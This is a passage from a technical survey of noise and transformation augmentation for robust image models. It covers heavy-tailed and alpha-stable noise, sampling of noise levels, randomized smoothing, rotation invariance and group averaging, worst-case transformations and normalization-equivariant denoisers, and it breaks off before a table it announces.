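A t-distributed perturbation with ν > 2 degrees of freedom can be written as δ = σZ√((ν−2)/W), where Z is a standard Gaussian vector and W is an independent chi-squared variable with ν degrees of freedom. All d coordinates share the same W. Given W, δ is Gaussian with standard deviation σ√((ν−2)/W) in each coordinate, so the t-distribution is a scale mixture of Gaussians. The average of (ν−2)/W is 1, so each coordinate has variance σ², the same as under Gaussian noise. As ν grows, the distribution approaches a Gaussian.

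The table compares distributions with equal variance in 3,072 dimensions. It measures length in multiples of the usual Gaussian length, σ√d.

| Noise | Median length | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.00 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | practically never | practically never |
| t, 10 degrees of freedom | 0.93 | 0.37% | 0.010% | below 0.001% |
| t, 5 degrees of freedom | 0.83 | 2.0% | 0.30% | 0.025% |
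| t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.65 | 3.1% | 0.95% | 0.21% |

In a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the 3.1% of draws that are at least twice the usual Gaussian length contribute 38% of the total variance. Because the variance is fixed, most other draws have to be shorter than usual, and the median length is only 0.65 times the Gaussian's. Multiplying the noise by 1.54 matches the Gaussian's median instead of its variance, and about 10% of draws are then at least twice the usual Gaussian length.

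The wider range also gives better coverage. The density of Gaussian noise falls exponentially in the squared length, while the density of the t-distribution falls only as a power of the length. The density ratio of any Gaussian test distribution to a t training distribution therefore stays bounded. For 3 degrees of freedom, maximising the ratio of the two densities gives, in high dimensions,

M ≈ √((d+3)/2) · (σ_P/σ)³ · exp(σ²/(2σ_P²))

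where σ_P is the test level and σ² is the variance of the training noise. For Gaussian training at level 0.3 and a test level of 0.2, M was about 10⁵⁴¹. Replacing the training noise with a t of the same variance lowers it to 36. At a test level of 0.6, M falls from infinity to about 360.

With an M of 36, the test loss could still be 36 times the training loss. Most of this comes from the square-root factor, which is 39 for a CIFAR-10 image and arises because the lengths of Gaussian test noise fall in a narrow band, while the t distribution spreads its draws over a wide one. This is unlikely to matter in practice, as with the gaps between five fixed noise levels. Very weak test noise is a more serious problem, because the exponential factor makes M about 10²⁰ when the test level is a tenth of σ. Adding some clean or nearly clean images to the training set fixes this.

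The better coverage from heavy-tailed noise helps only if the model can use it. In a linear model with squared loss, only the covariance of the noise matters, so t and Gaussian noise with the same covariance give the same solution. A neural network can do better if it learns to respond differently to weak and strong noise. It can estimate the noise level from a single image with thousands of pixels, for example from how much neighbouring pixels differ.

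### Large shifts and isolated spikes

Heavy-tailed noise can look very different depending on whether the coordinates share a random level. Suppose each pixel value instead gets independent t-distributed noise, again with 3 degrees of freedom and standard deviation 0.25. Each value on its own has the same distribution as before, but the images look different.

When all the values in an image share one noise level, the whole image is lightly or heavily noisy. Drawing the noise independently for each value instead gives most images close to the same total noise, with isolated spikes in each. In a typical image, about ten of the 3,072 values change by more than five standard deviations, whereas Gaussian noise would produce a change that large in only about one image in 570.

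Independent noise produces a draw twice as long as usual about once in 700 draws, nearly always because a single value has changed by 24 or more, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Clipping pixels to this scale turns that value black or white. Every change is then at most 1, and the total length again hardly varies between draws.

Clipping also limits noise with a shared level, but less severely. In a uniformly mid-grey image, no value can change by more than 0.5, so the length of the perturbation cannot exceed 27.7, twice the usual length of Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25. Trainers who clip should therefore measure the noise after clipping, because clipping may have removed the heavy tail they chose.

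The choice between the two depends on the likely test conditions. A shared level suits a camera whose pictures all become noisier in poor light, or a sensor whose overall error varies from day to day. Independent heavy tails suit faulty pixels and short bursts of interference. If both kinds of error occur, the trainer can combine the two approaches.

### Alpha-stable noise

The main experiments with independent heavy-tailed noise come from Yuan and colleagues. They use symmetric alpha-stable distributions, a family that contains the Gaussian and for which there is usually no simple density formula. The family is easier to define by its characteristic function, the average of e^(itX) for noise X centred at zero:

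E[e^(itX)] = exp(−γ|t|^α)

The exponent α, between 0 and 2, sets how heavy the tails are, and the dispersion γ sets the scale. The distribution is Gaussian at α = 2 and Cauchy at α = 1. For α below 2, the probability of exceeding a large value x falls in proportion to x^(−α). Doubling a large threshold therefore halves the probability of exceeding it under Cauchy noise, compared with dividing it by eight under a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.

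Alpha-stable distributions are called "stable" because a sum of independent draws has the same shape as a single draw. By the central limit theorem, sums of many independent contributions approach a Gaussian if the variance is finite. If the variance is infinite, any limit is an alpha-stable distribution. Yuan and colleagues give this as their theoretical reason for choosing this family, and cite its use in modeling noise in telephone lines, laser gyroscopes and power-line communication.

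For each α, from 2 down to 0.5, they made ten noisy copies of each dataset and added the clean data. They tried a range of dispersions for each α and reported results for the best one. The paper describes no separate validation data for this choice, so the results may be optimistic. They also trained on different tail weights together, with two noisy copies for each of six values of α between 0.9 and 2.

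The table gives their percentage accuracy on CIFAR10-C and on MNIST-C, a similar corrupted version of MNIST. The averages cover all corruptions in each dataset.

| Training | MNIST-C average | CIFAR10-C average | CIFAR10-C impulse noise | Defocus blur | Glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.61 | 60.45 | 49.11 | 66.86 | 33.44 |
| Gaussian | 45.59 | 65.29 | 62.99 | 64.69 | 58.31 |
| Cauchy | 46.32 | 68.91 | 75.56 | 69.40 | 66.63 |
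| Several tail weights | 51.46 | 68.46 | 74.23 | 70.25 | 65.45 |

On CIFAR10-C, Cauchy noise beat Gaussian noise by 3.6 points on average and by 12.6 points on impulse noise, which sets random pixels to extreme values. Clipping probably explains much of the gain on impulse noise. With a Cauchy scale of 0.1, about 6% of the added values are larger than the full range from black to white. Clipping turns these pixels black or white, so the training images contain something very close to impulse noise.

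The gains on blur are more interesting because the training noise doesn't resemble blur. Gaussian training lowered accuracy on defocus blur, while Cauchy training raised it. Cauchy noise may help because it changes most pixels only slightly, so the network can still learn from fine detail. Alternatively, the tuning may have happened to favour the Cauchy models.

On MNIST-C, training with Cauchy noise did only 0.7 points better than training with Gaussian noise, and on rescaled digits it did worse than training on clean images (23.51% against 27.21%). Training on several tail weights beat Gaussian noise by 5.9 points. When the shape of the test noise is unknown, mixing tail weights therefore looks safer than using Cauchy noise alone.

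How the tail weights are mixed also matters. Yuan and colleagues drew the noise for each value from a mixture of the six distributions, so every image contained all of them. This worked less well than giving each image a single tail weight. A likely reason is that each image has so many values that the mixture makes all images noisy in much the same way.

The experiments also included two time series datasets, heartbeat recordings and hand movements in Brazilian sign language, which were tested without clipping. Averaged over the test noises, the Cauchy-trained networks were more accurate than the Gaussian-trained ones by about 8% on the heartbeats and about 16% on the hand movements, in relative terms. The relative gains on images were 8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.7% on MNIST. However, the time series datasets have only 100 and 90 training examples, and most of the test noises were heavy-tailed.

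Yuan and colleagues recommend an α of about 1 and advise against 0.5. Training at 0.5 did very well on extremely spiky test noise, but such spiky test data are rare. It also slightly lowered accuracy on milder noise and gave unstable results on the heartbeat data. In trials with α below 0.5, clipping affected about a third of the pixel values.

The networks were very small. The MNIST network in the main experiment had three layers of three units each, and the CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet-20. Varying the width and depth did not change the conclusions, but the baselines were still weak. Kireev and colleagues trained a larger ResNet-18 with Gaussian noise on half the images and reached 85.0% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. It is unclear how much Cauchy noise would add to a Gaussian baseline that strong.

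### Mixing Gaussian levels

Training with a mix of Gaussian noise levels may give much of the benefit of a heavy-tailed distribution. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis, 2021) adds Gaussian noise to each example at a level drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum. That maximum is 1.7 times the root-mean-square level, so very large shifts remain very unlikely.

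Their full method trains on the clean image and adds a consistency penalty for differences in predicted class probabilities between the clean image and a noisy copy. They show that, for small noise, the average penalty is proportional to the average noise variance, which is a third of the squared maximum level. As in Bishop's analysis, the distribution of levels then matters only through this average variance. Any further advantage of mixing levels must come from noise too strong for this approximation.

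The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 in per cent. The noise columns are averages over impulse, shot and speckle noise. They exclude Gaussian noise, which would favour these methods.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 noise | CIFAR-10 impulse noise | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.3 | 60.3 | 57.1 | 75.8 | 30.6 |
| Fixed level, 0.1 | 90.4 | 85.2 | 80.2 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
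| Random level, up to 0.2 | 91.6 | 89.9 | 89.1 | 67.8 | 65.5 |
| Random level with consistency penalty | 93.6 | 90.9 | 89.4 | 72.8 | 68.4 |

Training with random noise levels did better than training with a fixed level on both clean and noisy images. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the fixed-level method also adds noise at test time and averages predictions over ten noisy copies. The random levels also have a slightly higher root-mean-square level (0.115 against 0.1). Still, the result agrees with Kireev and colleagues' finding that a network trained at one noise level specialises in that level.

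On impulse noise, the network trained with Gaussian noise at random levels reached 89.1% accuracy, compared with 75.6% for the smaller network trained with Cauchy noise. The networks differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the 89.1% shows that a network can become robust to spikes without training on them. A fair test of heavy tails should therefore compare them with Gaussian noise at random levels rather than at a single fixed level.

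### Allocating training over noise levels

Drawing noise levels uniformly, a natural default, can neglect weak noise. Gnansambandam and Chan (2020) studied this in *One Size Fits All* for image denoising, where a network has to recover a clean image from a noisy one. They compared one denoiser for all levels with separate denoisers, each trained for a narrow range.

Their levels ran from 0 to 100, for pixel values from 0 to 255. They measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared error, in decibels (dB). With uniform sampling, the shared denoiser matched the separate one at the highest levels. At levels below 10, it was 0.80 dB worse, which means its mean squared error was about 20% higher.

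The main reason is probably that squared errors are much larger at high noise. Even the best denoisers have about 26 times the error at levels 90 to 100 as at levels below 10. A 1% improvement at the highest levels lowers the average loss about 26 times as much as a 1% improvement at the lowest, so training favours improvements at high noise.

Matching the test distribution of noise levels already minimises the average loss, so Gnanasambandam and Chan consider two other goals. One is to minimise the average loss while keeping the gap to the separate denoisers below a limit at every noise level. The other is to minimise the largest gap, which requires no knowledge of the test distribution.

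For both goals, their algorithm trains on the current allocation, measures the gap at each level, and moves more training examples to the levels where the gap is too large. They repeated this 25 times, with ten passes over the data each time. The algorithm is guaranteed to converge to the best allocation only when the set of possible denoisers is convex, as with linear denoisers, and not for neural networks.

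The table gives the share of training examples for some of their ten ranges of levels and the resulting gaps in dB.

| Level | Gap, uniform sampling | Share, 0.4 dB limit | Gap, 0.4 dB limit | Share, smallest largest gap | Gap, smallest largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 0.80 | 32.7% | 0.40 | 81.3% | 0.18 |
| 10–20 | 0.32 | 12.0% | 0.27 | 7.6% | 0.19 |
| 20–30 | 0.19 | 9.4% | 0.20 | 3.4% | 0.17 |
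| 40–50 | 0.08 | 6.8% | 0.10 | 1.3% | 0.13 |
| 90–100 | 0.00 | 6.1% | 0.04 | 0.8% | 0.14 |

To make the gaps nearly equal, the algorithm put 81.3% of examples in the lowest range and about 1% in each of the highest ranges. This reduced performance by only 0.14 dB at the highest noise levels. The resulting noise is heavy-tailed, with nearly 6% of examples at more than twice the root-mean-square level of about 19. Here the tail is heavy because most of the training uses weak noise and a little uses strong noise.

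As a rule of thumb for noise levels from 0 to 50, Gnansambandam and Chan suggest drawing 70%, 15%, 8%, 5% and 2% of the training examples from successive ranges of ten. Three different denoising networks trained this way came reasonably close to equal gaps. A trainer can also start by sampling each level in inverse proportion to the squared error of a denoiser trained for it. Based on their figures, 56% of the examples would then come from the lowest range.

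The exact shares are unlikely to carry over to classification, where the loss grows differently with the noise. But the same problem can arise, since very noisy images usually have higher losses and so influence training more. Keeping half of each batch clean, which worked well for Kireev and colleagues, is a simple way to shift training towards weak noise.

If plausible levels span several orders of magnitude, the trainer can sample the logarithm of the level instead of the level. With levels between 0.01 and 1, sampling the level uniformly puts 91% of examples above 0.1, while sampling its logarithm uniformly puts half there. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm is Gaussian, gives more weight to the middle of the range and allows occasional levels outside it.

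### When the shape of the noise makes little difference

Heavy tails are less useful when the test noise is known. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) compares many noise distributions for randomised smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an input and outputs the most common answer. If one answer is common enough, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result.

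Because smoothing adds noise at test time, the user knows P exactly. Yang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on one noise distribution and smoothed them with another, keeping the noise level at 0.5. For every test noise, training on the same noise gave the best accuracy on inputs with no other perturbation. They conclude that a classifier relies on properties of the particular noise it trained on.

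In one test, noise with density proportional to (1 + ‖δ‖²/λ)^(−a), a multivariate Student-t, only matched Gaussian noise for guarantees against perturbations of limited Euclidean length, even after tuning. This is unsurprising, since the t is nearly Gaussian for large a. The test also contained none of the large, unpredictable shifts in noise level that would favour a heavy tail.

Uniform noise, which has no tail, gave the best guarantees when the limit was on the sum of the absolute pixel changes. At a limit of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, it gave guaranteed correct answers for 59% of images, compared with 39% for Laplace noise. On ImageNet, the figures were 49% and 40%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tail matters less than the shape of the surfaces on which the noise density is constant, which are cubes for uniform noise and spheres for Gaussian noise.

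Much of the advantage of uniform noise came from easier training, and the size of the advantage depended on the network. At equal variance, a fully connected network reached the same accuracy with uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise. Uniform noise gave higher accuracy with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and the difference was larger with the newer Wide ResNet. The differences disappeared when Yang and colleagues applied a fixed random-looking rotation to the noise before adding it.

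Gaussian and uniform noise probably had similar effects in Rusak and colleagues' experiments because summing many inputs makes the noise nearly Gaussian. Each first-layer unit in a fully connected network sums all 3,072 inputs. A first-layer unit in a Wide ResNet sums only 27, so it can still respond to the shape of the noise distribution. A rotation that mixes all the coordinates also makes the noise itself nearly Gaussian.

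Jacobson and colleagues make the same argument about weights, where each layer adds up many small errors. Their test with Laplace noise on the weights of CIFAR-100 networks supports it, even though Laplace noise exceeds four standard deviations about 55 times as often as Gaussian noise. For each scale b of test noise, the table gives the best accuracy in per cent among the training levels they tried.

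| Test noise | Best Gaussian training | Best Laplace training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.01 | 78.30 | 78.67 | 0.37 |
| b = 0.02 | 76.66 | 76.79 | 0.13 |
| b = 0.03 | 73.53 | 73.60 | 0.07 |
| b = 0.04 | 68.00 | 68.27 | 0.27 |

Training on the right shape gained at most 0.37 points. At the three stronger test levels, this gain is smaller than the variation in accuracy between noise draws. The comparison also used four levels of Laplace noise but only three of Gaussian noise, which gives the Laplace models a slight advantage. When errors are independent and have finite variance, choosing a good noise level therefore matters much more than matching the shape.

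The result does not extend to Cauchy errors, because their variance is infinite and their sum does not approach a Gaussian. The average of a thousand independent Cauchy errors has the same distribution as a single one. The result also does not extend to errors that share a random scale, because adding up many errors does not average out a factor they all share. An example is a chip on which every weight becomes less accurate as the temperature rises.

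### Rare large draws and the gradient

Heavy tails make training noisier, because a few large draws can dominate the gradient. With squared loss in a linear model, the part of the gradient due to noise alone is 2(w'δ)δ. This term is quadratic in the noise, so its variance depends on the noise's fourth moment. For a t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom, the mean square of this term is (ν−2)/(ν−4) times as large as for a Gaussian of equal variance. This factor is 1.33 at ν = 10 and 3 at ν = 5. It is infinite at ν = 4 or below, so noise with 3 degrees of freedom gives gradients with infinite variance even though its own variance is finite.

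Cross-entropy loss tolerates heavier tails because its slope with respect to the network's outputs is bounded. For a fixed network of ordinary ReLU layers, the gradient with respect to the weights therefore grows at most about linearly with the noise, so it has finite variance whenever the noise does. With unclipped Cauchy noise, even the expected loss can be infinite. Training on a fixed set of noisy copies, as Yuan and colleagues did, still gives a finite loss, but the result may depend heavily on a few extreme draws.

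Clipping the inputs removes the infinite values. Gradient clipping, another common remedy, shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. Clipping each example's gradient separately prevents one extreme draw from dominating a batch. It also reduces the influence of large shifts, so a very low limit cancels the benefit of using a heavy tail.

It is often better to cap the noise level itself. Above some level, the noise hides the content of the image, and a classifier can do no better than predict how common each class is. Training on stronger noise wastes examples. You can find a sensible cap by training a network at one high level and checking whether it still does clearly better than guessing. With 3 degrees of freedom, a cap at five times the root-mean-square level affects only 0.2% of draws, but these contribute 16% of the variance.

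In a batch of 128 examples, a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom produces on average four draws at least twice the usual length, but about one batch in 55 contains none. Dividing the distribution of levels into 128 slices of equal probability and drawing one level from each prevents this. The training distribution stays the same, but every batch contains three or four of these large shifts.

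## Encoding known invariances such as rotation

For some perturbations, the trainer knows that the correct output should stay the same, as well as how strong the perturbation is likely to be. For example, the digits on a parcel keep their meaning when the parcel lies at a slight angle, so the correct reading is invariant to small rotations. Rotation is the main example here because it has an exact formula, unlike snow or the rewordings that a language model should ignore.

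### Why pixel noise does not cover rotation

A 28×28 image of a 1 might be a white bar 20 pixels long and 2 pixels wide on a black background, with black as 0 and white as 1. Rotating the bar by 30 degrees about its centre leaves only 8 of its 40 white pixels in place, ignoring partly covered pixels at the edges. The other 32 turn black and 32 black pixels turn white, so the Euclidean distance between the two images is √64 = 8. An entirely black image is closer to the original, at √40 ≈ 6.3, even though it contains no digit.

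Gaussian noise of level 0.29 also has a typical length of 8, but it almost never points in the direction of the rotation. The probability that even half of a draw's length lies along that direction is below 10⁻⁵⁰. A typical draw would move the image by 8 in that direction only if the noise level were 8, which is eight times the difference between black and white.

The rotated versions of an image form a curve with one parameter, the angle, in a space of 784 dimensions. Random rotations put all their probability on this curve, while pixel noise spreads over every direction. Bishop's analysis of small noise implies that small random rotations add a penalty proportional to v(g't)², where t is the change in the image per degree of rotation, v is the variance of the training angle, and g is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. This penalty makes the output less sensitive only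 to changes along the curve. Pixel noise makes it less sensitive to changes in all directions, including those that distinguish one digit from another.

### Averaging over a group

*A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) shows what random transformations add when an invariance is exact. It starts from a group, which is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, the inverse of every member, and the result of applying any two members in turn. All rotations about a point form a group, as do a mirror flip and no change together. The orbit of an image is the set of all versions of it that the group can produce.

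Training draws a transformation g uniformly from the group for each image at each step. For rotations, it draws the angle uniformly from the full circle. Over many steps, this minimises the loss averaged over the whole orbit.

Their central result holds for any function f of the data, including the loss and its gradient. Write f̄(x) for the average of f(gx) over the group. If the transformed data have the same distribution as the original data, f̄ has the same mean as f, and

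variance of f(X) = variance of f̄(X) + average over X of the variance of f(gX) over g

The last term can't be negative, so averaging never increases the variance. It reduces the variance most when f changes a lot along an orbit.

Suppose a trainer wants to estimate the average brightness of the left cheek from n photographs of faces. The two cheeks have the same average brightness, and each varies between photographs with variance 1. The left cheek alone gives an estimate with variance 1/n. Adding a mirror image of every photograph averages the two cheeks and gives a variance of (1 + ρ)/(2n), where ρ is the correlation between them. This halves the variance if the cheeks vary independently, but reduces it by only 10% if shared lighting raises the correlation to 0.8, because the mirror image then adds little new information.

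Chen and colleagues confirmed the halving in a simulation with 100 independent Gaussian values whose means stayed the same when their order was reversed. They found that larger groups can help much more, with an efficiency gain of about d/2 for a two-layer network whose d inputs can shift around a circle. That result relies on restrictive assumptions, such as quadratic activations and far more examples than parameters.

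The theory does not cover pixel noise because, as Chen and colleagues point out, adding noise always changes the distribution of the data at least slightly. Crops do not form a group, because a crop cannot be undone, but the variance still falls if cropping leaves the distribution unchanged.

Symmetries in real data are often only approximate. An upside-down cat is still a cat, but few photographs show one, so rotating training images by arbitrary angles preserves their labels but changes their distribution. A model with limited capacity then uses some of it to fit images that will rarely occur in practice.

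The cheek example shows how an approximate symmetry can help with little data and hurt with a lot. Suppose the true averages of the two cheeks differ by D, perhaps because the light usually comes from one side. The mirrored estimate now has a bias of D/2, and with independent cheeks its mean squared error is

D²/4 + 1/(2n)

compared with 1/n without mirroring. Mirroring therefore helps only when n is below 2/D². For D = 0.2, the limit is 50 photographs. Chen and colleagues derive the same kind of trade-off for approximate invariance in general. Their image experiment also fits the pattern, since flips and crops improved a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 more when it had only half of the training data.

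### How far to rotate

A 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so training a digit classifier on rotations over the full circle gives it contradictory labels. If the two shapes matched exactly, the classifier could not distinguish them and would get half of them wrong, even when they were upright. With ten equally common digits, accuracy would fall by 10 percentage points. Real handwriting contains a few clues, such as the curl of the tail, so the loss would be somewhat smaller.

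The rotation range has to stop before the label changes, taking into account any tilt already in the data. If handwritten digits lean by up to 20 degrees and training rotates them by up to 30, the training images are tilted by up to 50 degrees. Confusion between 6 and 9 starts at 90 degrees, where a 6 turned one way looks like a 9 turned the other way. For these digits, the added rotation should stay below 70 degrees.

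The range can also be too narrow. Modas (2022) warns in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* that training on rotations of up to 10 degrees may not give robustness to larger ones. If the test tilts are uncertain, the trainer can usually train on a somewhat wider range than the tilts they expect, because a single angle is easy to cover.

Rotations within a limited range, such as 30 degrees either way, do not form a group, because two turns of 20 degrees make one of 40. A classifier that gave the same answer for every possible image and its rotation by 30 degrees would also be invariant to six such rotations, which make a half turn, so it could not tell a 6 from a 9.

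*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) avoids this by requiring the same prediction only within a transformation set, which contains the versions of one image that occur in the data. The sets must not overlap. Upright and slightly tilted versions of a 6 can then form one set and those of a 9 another, with no images in between to connect them.

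Using the same rotation range for every class is safer than giving each class its own, unless the classes really differ in how they appear in use. A 0 or an 8 can turn much further than a 6 and keep its label, but if only the 0s and 8s appear upside down in training, the model can learn that any inverted digit is a 0 or an 8. It may even learn this from the black corners that rotation leaves in the image.

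### Learning the range

Augerino (Benton et al., 2020) learns the range together with the network. For rotations, the angle is r·u, where u is uniform between −1 and 1. The loss then has a gradient with respect to r, so ordinary training can adjust it. Since larger rotations usually raise the training loss, minimising it alone would tend to shrink r to zero. Augerino therefore adds a term that favours wide ranges. In use, the model averages its predictions over several random transformations.

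The method is most convincing when the loss stays nearly flat up to the angle where labels start to conflict and then rises steeply. A wide choice of rewards then leads to about the same range. If the loss rises gradually, the reward largely determines the answer. Suppose the loss increases by 0.02(r/90)² and the reward is λr/90. The best range is then

r = 90 · λ/0.04

so λ = 0.01 gives 22.5 degrees, and λ = 0.02 gives 45. The learned range in this case tells the trainer little about the data.

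The training loss can also fail to reveal that a range is too wide. If the training set contains 6s but no 9s, r can grow to a half turn without raising the loss, and the model will then classify 9s as 6s. If the set contains both digits, a large network might memorise the small differences between its inverted 6s and upright 9s, which would also keep the loss low. The trainer can catch both problems by measuring the loss on separate labelled images and looking at samples from the ends of the learned range.

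### Asking for too much invariance

Training against every pixel change up to a distance large enough to include rotations can teach the model wrong labels. In the white bar example, including a tilt of 30 degrees requires a distance of 8. But adding a horizontal stroke 8 pixels long and 2 wide, which turns the 1 into a 7, moves the image by only √16 = 4. Training with the original label on every image within a distance of 8 would teach the model that a 7 is a 1, and even that a blank image is a 1.

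Tramèr and colleagues studied this kind of failure in 2020 by making small changes to images that changed the class according to human judges but not the classifier's prediction. Models trained or certified to resist pixel attacks were more prone to this error, so their higher measured robustness came partly from not responding to changes that mattered. An attack test that always keeps the original label counts these errors as correct predictions.

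The problem is less likely with rotations over a carefully chosen range, because the trainer can inspect all of it. It takes a minute to look at a digit rotated in 5-degree steps, while no one can look through all the pixel changes within a distance of 8.

### Random and worst-case transformations

Once the range is set, training can draw transformations at random or search for damaging ones. Yang and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house number photos. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, about a tenth of the image's width.

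For the test, they followed Engstrom and colleagues' 2019 paper *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and five shifts in each of the two directions, and counted an image as correct only if the classifier was right every time. This grid search found more errors than following the gradient, and it is practical because there are only three parameters. A finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly.

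The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-32 in per cent, averaged over five training runs. "Worst of ten" means training on the most damaging of ten random transformations. The consistency penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities for an image and for its transformed version.

| Training | SVHN, original images | SVHN, all 775 | CIFAR-10, original images | CIFAR-10, all 775 |
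|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.48 | 18.85 | 92.11 | 9.52 |
| Random | 93.97 | 82.60 | 89.93 | 58.29 |
| Worst of ten | 96.03 | 90.35 | 91.76 | 71.17 |
| Random with penalty | 96.16 | 90.69 | 89.33 | 73.50 |
| Worst of ten with penalty | 96.13 | 92.71 | 90.41 | 77.47 |

Random transformations brought most of the improvement, raising the CIFAR-10 figure from 9.52% to 58.29%. Taking the worst of ten added another 13 points. Random sampling helped much more here than random pixel noise did against pixel attacks. Ten draws cover three dimensions reasonably well, and using 20 added little.

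Training on random transformations with the penalty did slightly better on both datasets than training on the worst of ten transformations without it, and it needs no search. However, Yang and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the test images, which favours the penalised methods. They report that these methods stayed ahead over a wide range of strengths.

Requiring 775 correct answers out of 775 is also strict, since an image counts as a failure whether the model gets one combination wrong or most of them. If parcels arrive at random angles, the relevant measure is accuracy averaged over angles, which can't be lower than the figure in the table and may be far higher. Training on randomly drawn rotations could then be good enough. Training on the worst of ten draws is a better fit for a camera that sees the same obstacle from many angles in succession.

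On SVHN, every method with a search or a penalty also improved accuracy on the original images. Yang and colleagues prove that robustness to transformations need not reduce accuracy in the limit of unlimited data. If the label does not depend on which version of an image appears, the best prediction is the same throughout a transformation set. A classifier that makes this prediction everywhere is invariant on the set, so its worst loss there equals its ordinary loss. No other classifier can have a lower worst loss, because the worst loss on a set is never below the average.

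The proof requires that the transformation sets do not overlap and that the model is flexible enough to represent the invariant solution. House numbers naturally vary in orientation, so training on tilted digits also improves accuracy on the original test images. CIFAR-10 photographs are mostly upright, and all four robust methods lowered accuracy on the original images by 0.4 to 2.8 points.

Kamath and colleagues reported in 2021 that training networks on progressively larger rotations made them progressively weaker against pixel attacks, and that training against larger pixel attacks made them weaker against rotations. They also proved that such a trade-off exists in a simple statistical model. Anyone who needs both kinds of robustness therefore has to measure both after every change to Q.

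### Building the symmetry into the network

The alternative to sampling transformations during training is to use an architecture that is invariant to them by construction. Such networks usually consist of equivariant layers, whose output rotates or shifts along with the input, followed by a step that discards the orientation or position. Convolution is a familiar example of an equivariant layer, since shifting the image shifts the features, except for effects from image borders and downsampling.

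A symmetry built into the network holds for every input, including inputs unlike the training data, while a network trained on random rotations is only approximately invariant and may lose that invariance on unfamiliar images. Building in the symmetry can also make better use of data. Chen and colleagues compare augmented training with fitting only models that satisfy the symmetry. The two are equivalent for estimating a Gaussian mean, but augmentation cannot always match the constrained fit. If only one setting of the parameters satisfies the symmetry, constrained fitting identifies it immediately, while augmentation only reduces the error.

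Their formula also shows when augmentation is redundant. If every model near the solution already has the symmetry, the gradient is the same along each orbit, so augmentation has no variance to remove. Randomly rotating the inputs of a network that is exactly invariant to rotation only adds computation.

The built-in symmetry has to match the perturbations, though. Yang and colleagues tested a G-ResNet44, which is built around quarter turns, reflections and shifts. Without random rotations in training, it classified only 16.85% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at all 775 combinations, because symmetry under quarter turns doesn't make a network invariant to a tilt of 20 degrees. With random rotations, it reached 71.64%, compared with 58.29% for an ordinary ResNet-32 with the same augmentation.

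Yang and colleagues conclude that augmentation with the penalty matches or beats specialised networks. On CIFAR-10, the penalised network did have the higher worst-case accuracy, at 73.50% against 71.64%. But the specialised network scored 93.08% on original images, nearly four points more than the penalised one. The networks also differ in depth, and the specialised one was trained without the penalty. The researchers leave combining the penalty with a specialised network to later work.

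The choice between augmentation and built-in symmetry is less settled for large models, because more data and longer training can replace some built-in knowledge. In 2024, Brehmer and colleagues compared transformers with and without built-in symmetry on simulated rigid bodies. With augmentation and long enough training, the transformers without built-in symmetry matched the data efficiency of the equivariant ones. The equivariant models still did better at every computing budget they tested.

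The part of AlphaFold 3, a 2024 protein-structure system, that generates atom positions has no built-in rotational symmetry, even though a molecule's properties do not depend on its orientation. It learns from randomly rotated molecules instead. Its success shows that excellent results do not require built-in symmetry, but knowing whether leaving it out helped would require a comparison with a matched equivariant version. Building symmetry in is still the better first choice when data is limited or exact symmetry matters. Random transformations are easier to try when there is plenty of data and the architecture already runs efficiently.

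### A symmetry that extends to new noise levels

Sometimes a built-in symmetry helps against a perturbation that seems unrelated to it. Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, build in a rule about brightness and contrast, and the resulting denoisers cope much better with noise levels missing from training. The rule is

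f(ay + b) = a·f(y) + b   for every a > 0 and every b

where y is the noisy image and f(y) the denoised one. If the contrast of the input doubles and its brightness rises by 10, the same must happen to the output.

A simple wrapper around any network enforces this. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation s of the image's pixel values, subtracts μ from each pixel and divides by s. It then passes the result through the network, multiplies the output by s and adds μ. Changing the input's brightness or contrast changes μ and s but not what the network receives, so the final output undergoes the same change as the input.

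The wrapper also does not exclude any function that obeys the rule. An image y that is not a single flat shade equals s times its normalised version plus μ, so the rule implies that f(y) equals s times f of the normalised version, plus μ. Saied and Fleuret measured no extra time on a graphics processor, whereas an earlier method that constrained every layer made training 1.6 times slower. The restoring step is essential, because a version that normalised the input but did not restore the output did worse than an ordinary network even at the training noise level.

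Scaling an image also scales its noise. Suppose an image patch has a contrast (the standard deviation of its clean pixel values) of 5 and a noise level of 10, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Multiplying the patch by nine gives a contrast of 45 and a noise level of 90. A denoiser that obeys the rule must treat the two patches alike, so training it to clean the first also trains it to clean the second. The ratio of contrast to noise is what matters, and because natural images contain both flat and busy patches, even a single noise level produces a wide range of ratios.

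Saied and Fleuret quantify this by the distance Δ between the noisy and the clean patch after normalisation. For a patch of d pixels with contrast σ_x and noise level σ,

Δ² ≈ d / (1 + σ_x²/σ²)

For each training level, the table gives the percentage of patches at other noise levels whose Δ values fell within the middle 95% of that level's Δ values.

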